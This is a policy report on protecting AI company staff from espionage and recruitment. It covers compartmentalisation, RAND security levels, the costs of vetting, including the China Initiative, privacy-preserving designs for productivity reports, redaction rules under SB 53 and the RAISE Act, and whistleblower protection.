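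Limits on access reduce what a recruited employee can hand over. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting research ideas. Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets into groups and letting employees see only the ones they need. The study gives the example of an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on it. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. In a company with formal compartments, someone with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer. Anyone who recruits Dr Chen can then get only that summary of the recipe.

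Compartments also make each person inside them more valuable to a spy. If only eight people know the recipe, a report that singles out their team does more harm than it would in a company where hundreds of people know it.

Contact reporting means telling the company's security staff about odd or persistent approaches, as the Google engineer did when he reported a woman he had met at a gym. Reporting can stop an approach early and protect colleagues, since a recruiter may try several people. Americans with security clearances must report foreign travel and close, continuing contacts with foreigners, but most AI researchers have no clearance, so their employer decides what they must report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require only staff with access to the most sensitive ideas to disclose relationships.

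Travel briefings and training prepare people for recruitment approaches. A briefing might have made the GE Aviation engineer more suspicious when a Chinese university invited him to speak. Britain's "Think Before You Link" campaign teaches people to recognise a fake online profile, realise the danger, report it and remove the contact. The same habits would help against the fake consultancies described in the Five Eyes bulletin.

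Training people to resist elicitation, in which a stranger draws out secrets through seemingly ordinary conversation, is harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed because their field encourages open discussion and they may not know which technical details are secret. Specific warnings would help. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that US intelligence agencies should quickly tell developers about foreign attempts to target them, through both classified and unclassified channels, though most researchers could receive only the unclassified warnings.

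Support for threatened staff can include guards, temporary housing, legal help and a trusted person to call. Someone who can safely ask for help has less reason to give in. This support matters most for a common form of extortion that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. The recruiter persuades someone to do a small improper favour, then reveals that it was a serious offence and threatens to expose them. Firing everyone who admits to such a favour makes the threat more effective, so companies have good reason to treat early confessions leniently.

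A company can also help staff remove their home addresses from websites that sell personal data, like those Ji Chaoqun used to buy background reports for Chinese intelligence. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a single state website to ask all registered data brokers to delete their information. These requests don't remove public property or court records. An employer can do very little for relatives who live under a hostile government, except perhaps help them emigrate.

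### What developers say they do

Developers have disclosed some of their measures, mostly those meant to prevent theft. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms and a practice called "information tenting", under which staff could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues who had access to it. A year earlier, the newspaper reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting because of concerns about Chinese espionage. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a security standard that included two-person approval for access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The standard was not designed to stop the most sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

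Less is publicly known about help for staff who receive threats. OpenAI told employees to hide their badges during its 2025 lockdown, a measure that cost almost nothing. Expensive protection tends to go to executives. For example, Meta spent about $27 million in 2024 on security for Mark Zuckerberg and his family.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how complete these programmes are. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) that it was unclear whether leading developers used practices such as insider-threat detection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends in its *Foundational Security Practices* that companies set up programmes to detect insider threats.

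RAND's five security levels give a rough way to compare companies. Each level matches a stronger attacker:

- Levels 1 and 2 cover amateurs and opportunistic professional hackers. Level 2 adds security training, exit procedures for departing staff and protection for whistleblowers.
- Level 3 covers criminal groups and insiders. It adds screening of new hires, formal compartments and software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff.
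- Level 4 covers an operation by about 100 specialists with a year and $10 million. It adds travel approval, relationship reporting, reviews of publications and compulsory holidays, during which a colleague takes over the person's work and may notice misuse.
- Level 5 covers an operation by about 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion. It adds government-style clearances, a ban on remote work and possibly living quarters at the workplace.

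In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 of protection for their model weights and moving to level 3. If that was right, most had not yet reached the level meant to stop an insider. Ideas are harder to protect than weights, which a company can keep on a few servers.

### Whether the measures work

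Nobody has published a good test of these measures at an AI company. RAND's levels rest mainly on the judgement of 20 experts who took part in a May 2025 workshop. They rated which attacks each type of attacker could carry out and which defences would help, and the researchers then looked for levels that seemed too weak or too strong. The experts agreed that human intelligence, meaning attacks through people instead of computers, was the highest priority. Their judgement is useful for deciding where to look, but it can't show how many thefts a given measure prevents.

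Ding's case offers a rough check of these levels. Level 3 includes controls on copying text and software that watches for sensitive data leaving the company, which might have caught his uploads much sooner than Google did. Level 4 compares building-entry records with travel, which might have revealed that a colleague was scanning his badge while he was in China. But the right controls are easy to pick in hindsight, and the software would not have detected a thief who memorised a key idea and described it in conversation.

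Evidence from other fields suggests that training staff to spot fake recruiters would help only modestly. In a study published in 2025, researchers sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a San Diego health system over eight months. Trained staff fell for the emails less often than untrained staff, but the difference was less than two percentage points. Fake recruiters spend more time on each target than senders of phishing emails do, which gives the target more chances to notice something wrong but also more reasons to trust the recruiter.

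Screening also produces many false alarms, because spies are rare. In 2003, the US National Research Council calculated the results of a hypothetical polygraph programme for 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, even on generous assumptions about its accuracy. Software that looks for unusual behaviour has the same problem. A company can ask an innocent employee a few questions without doing much harm, but it does real harm if it treats every alarm as evidence of guilt.

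A developer could get better evidence fairly cheaply by sending staged recruiter messages to randomly chosen groups of trained and untrained employees, with their general consent, and comparing how many in each group report the message. If it published only each group's overall reporting rate, other developers could learn from the result without learning which employees had failed to report the message.

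### What security costs, and who pays

The first two RAND levels cost little because they are mostly ordinary good practice, but the higher levels would change how researchers live and work. Experts in the workshop disagreed sharply about whether this was worthwhile. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, so they were arguing about how much the secrets were worth.

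Vetting also creates records that would help an adversary. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Such files can cover relatives, debts, foreign contacts and past drug use. If a developer collected similar information to identify staff who might be open to blackmail, it would have to protect those records at least as carefully as its models.

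Personnel security may burden people born abroad the most. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe limiting the most sensitive ideas to people cleared by a single country and not routinely sharing them with foreign nationals. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many in the first group have since become citizens, but a clearance process that looks closely at foreign relatives would still be slower and more uncertain for them than for their colleagues.

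The Justice Department's China Initiative shows how suspicion can spread to people who don't deserve it. The department started the programme in 2018 to prosecute trade-secret theft and economic espionage linked to China. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published an analysis of the 77 cases it had identified. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while in many of the others prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese connections in grant applications. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted.

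The 90% figure doesn't prove bias, because a programme about China would probably have charged many people of Chinese heritage even if prosecutors had been fair. The small share of espionage and trade-secret charges is more troubling, because it suggests the programme had drifted from its purpose. When the department ended the initiative in February 2022, the official in charge said he had found no evidence that prejudice had driven the cases, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

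Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 US academics of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving the country, but 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. An Asian American scholars' group helped run the survey, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares who felt unsafe or had thought about leaving could be lower.

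Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists' addresses in published papers and found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75% after the initiative began. Roughly two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic, visa problems and better jobs in China probably explain part of the increase. Employees of AI companies also seldom apply for the federal grants that led to many of the charges, but they would notice if their employer questioned colleagues with Chinese names more often than others.

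When such people leave, a rival gains the expertise that security measures were supposed to protect. The best-known case is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, US officials accused him of communist sympathies and revoked his security clearance. They prevented him from leaving the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

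Employers can reduce this harm by basing each rule on what a person can access, whatever their nationality, and by supporting accused staff until there is real evidence against them. MIT paid for the legal defence of Gang Chen, an engineering professor arrested in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The University of Tennessee suspended and then dismissed Anming Hu, an engineer. A judge later acquitted him, and the university eventually gave him his job back. By then, colleagues at both universities had seen how differently the two employers treated an accused researcher.

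### Safer ways to write a report

Better report design costs researchers much less, since it changes a document instead of their lives. Suppose a developer drafts a report with this table and names the head of each team:

| Team | Type of work | Researchers | Average speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Capabilities | 120 | 1.8× |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 80 | 2.0× |
| Training efficiency | Capabilities | 8 | 4.0× |
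| Alignment | Safety | 30 | 1.4× |
| Oversight tools | Safety | 12 | 1.25× |

The draft contains two facts that are important for the public. AI is speeding up capabilities teams more than safety teams, and one small team now works four times as fast as before. The second fact would also interest recruiters and spies, and the draft would give them the team's name, size and leader.

The developer could change the draft in several ways:

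| Format | What the public sees of the efficiency team | What public oversight loses |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide average | Part of 250 researchers averaging 1.86× | The comparison of safety with capabilities |
| Two groups | Part of 208 capabilities researchers averaging 1.96×, beside 42 safety researchers averaging 1.36× | Differences within each group |
| Small team merged with pre-training | Part of 128 researchers averaging 1.94× | The sign that one team has sped up fourfold |
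| Ranges for size and speed-up | The same "1.5× or more" as the other capabilities teams | The size of the gap, and most changes over time |
| One-year delay | Everything, a year late | Early warning |
| Roles instead of names | Everything except the leader's name | A named person who answers for the work |
| Full table only for a regulator or auditor | Nothing | The chance to check the figures |

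The two-group version is probably the best of these for most readers. It keeps the safety comparison, which Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track, and hides the eight researchers among 208.

Leaving out a small team's figure may not hide it, because readers can sometimes calculate it from the other figures. If the developer left the efficiency team's row blank but published the company-wide figures, a reader could subtract the other teams and recover the 4.0×. Rounding the company average to 1.9× would still show that the missing figure was between 3.7× and 6.8×. Statisticians therefore often withhold a second row. If the developer also hid the oversight-tools team, readers could work out only that the 20 people in the two hidden teams averaged 2.35×, but they would no longer see that a safety team had barely sped up. Merging the efficiency team with pre-training would keep the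 safety team's result visible.

Ranges work only if several teams share each one. A top range of "more than 3×" would contain only the efficiency team. The ranges also have to stay the same across reports, or a reader could compare old and new boundaries to narrow down a team's figure.

Delaying publication gives staff limited protection. If a fifth of the eight-person efficiency team left each year, about six would still be there after a year. Delay would also leave the public with badly outdated information. With a six-month delay, readers in August 2026 would have learned that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development, when the share had already reached 26%. Delay makes more sense for news about a single project, and Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay before revealing which family an internal model belongs to.

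Replacing a name with a role helps only when several people hold that role. Anyone who knows the company can identify "the head of training efficiency", while "a senior research manager" might describe dozens of people.

Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee by adding random noise to a statistic, so that one person's data can change the published result only slightly. Suppose each researcher's speed-up lies between 1× and 9×. Changing one person's figure could move the average of a team of eight by as much as 1 (8 ÷ 8), but a company-wide average of 250 people by only 0.032 (8 ÷ 250). At a common privacy setting, the typical noise is the same size as that largest possible change. This noise would hardly affect the company-wide average, but the team's 4.0× might appear as 3× or 5×. It would also hide what each member contributed, though readers could still see that the team as a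 whole was unusually productive.

A developer can also avoid using staff data for some comparisons. Chan and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on tasks typical of safety research and of capabilities research. A widening gap between the scores would suggest that safety was falling behind, without revealing anything about a team. Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real research slow, such as vague goals and coordination with other people, so the scores would complement staff surveys but not replace them.

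Confidential reporting preserves the most detail for the people best placed to use it. A regulator with the full table could ask why one team had sped up fourfold and whether anyone was checking its work. But a leak becomes more likely as more people hold a sensitive document. To trace a leak, a developer could slightly vary the wording, but not the figures, in each recipient's copy. This is a version of the "canary traps" that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for secret research.

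### What the law allows developers and agencies to withhold

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, and investigators may later be able to find out what it was.

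New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow California's SB 53 closely, and the act has a similar redaction clause. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also listed employee privacy as a reason to redact, which SB 53 does not. A California developer that wanted to redact an engineer's name would have to argue that publishing it threatened public safety or broke a privacy law. It could more easily leave the name out of the first draft, since neither state requires developers to include it.

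Under the EU Code of Practice, companies should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safety or security measures if published. The EU's AI Office receives the model report itself, redacted only where national-security law requires it, and officials must keep it confidential under the AI Act.

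US government agencies have much broader powers to hide their staff:

- The CIA Act of 1949 exempts the agency from laws that would require it to disclose its employees' names, titles, salaries or numbers.
- The National Security Agency Act of 1959 gives similar protection to the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications.
- Section 424 of Title 10 of the US Code covers three defence intelligence agencies, including the one that runs spy satellites.
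- Section 130b of the same title lets the Defense Department withhold names, ranks, duty addresses and pay for people in overseas, sensitive or routinely deployable units.

These laws protect almost exactly the information in Chan and colleagues' headcount metric, so Congress has already accepted that staff numbers and salaries can be sensitive. But the laws are a poor model for AI companies. The two Title 10 provisions do not let officials withhold the information from Congress, and congressional committees and inspectors general oversee all of these agencies. A private developer that withheld the same information would have no comparable oversight.

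### Whether security will become an excuse for silence

Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can manage most disclosure risks by publishing high-level summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators through the secure channels that auditors already use in banking and other industries. They argue that confidentiality can also make companies more open with reviewers, because frank answers are less likely to embarrass them in the press. They admit that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a false statement would leave a written record.

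That last argument seems too optimistic. A written record deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the truth, and Bommasani and colleagues describe industries where discovery took decades. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policy should often favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources. They accept that some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor.

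Computer-security researchers have had a similar argument for decades. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), Hall, Mundahl and Park explain why their field distrusts the idea of keeping a system safe by hiding how it works. Secrecy can make an attack harder, but a company that relies on it may stop looking for weaknesses, and outsiders can't help find them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by publishing vague reports and assuming that this protects its staff, even though its credits pages still list them and nobody has trained them to recognise a fake recruiter.

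Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately, wait for it to fix the problem and then publish. The comparison with personal information is limited, because a company can repair software but can't give a researcher a new name or move their parents to another country. Hall and colleagues note that publishing supposedly anonymous data did harm that nobody could undo. This justifies more caution about personal information than about most technical facts, but not hiding company-wide figures that identify nobody.

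Developers already have other reasons to withhold information. Anthropic cited competition when it redacted METR's assessment. Staff safety could become an especially convenient reason, because questioning it might make critics seem indifferent to people's lives. SB 53's requirement to explain redactions helps, but a company might satisfy it by citing only "public safety".

The developer could explain a redaction more convincingly by stating roughly how many people the figure describes, what other public information could identify them, and whether it had considered merging or rounding the figure. An auditor with the full text could check those claims and say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The developer could also set a date for reviewing each redaction, since a figure about a team that no longer exists may not need protection.

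### Names that should stay public

Someone senior should sign a safety report, so that the public knows who is responsible if it turns out to be false. Chief executives and heads of safety are usually well known already, so signing adds little to their risk. This reasoning doesn't apply to the engineer who ran the tests.

Researchers may also want credit for finished work, since visibility helps their careers. A developer can credit them on a paper, let anyone decline, and leave out productivity rankings. A blanket ban on naming staff would protect some people who didn't ask for protection and would make it easier for the company to retain them.

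Whistleblowers should be able to choose whether to be named. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 open letter in which current and former AI company employees called for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. Six of its 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The other seven gave their names, which made the letter harder to dismiss.

SB 53 protects employees who report certain catastrophic dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Colleagues may still be able to identify who made a report if only two people on a team of eight knew about the problem. Bommasani and colleagues raise the possibility of covering contractors too, though they note that this would cost companies more.

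Strong personnel security can make whistleblowing harder. At level 4, RAND's insider-risk programme would examine the content of employees' messages and their unusual meetings. Software that flags an engineer for meeting a foreign agent could also flag one who met a journalist or a regulator. RAND's framework includes protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upward, but a developer would also have to stop its security team from using the monitoring to identify them. It could require someone outside the company's management to approve any search of an employee's messages, and exclude contacts with regulators from the monitoring.
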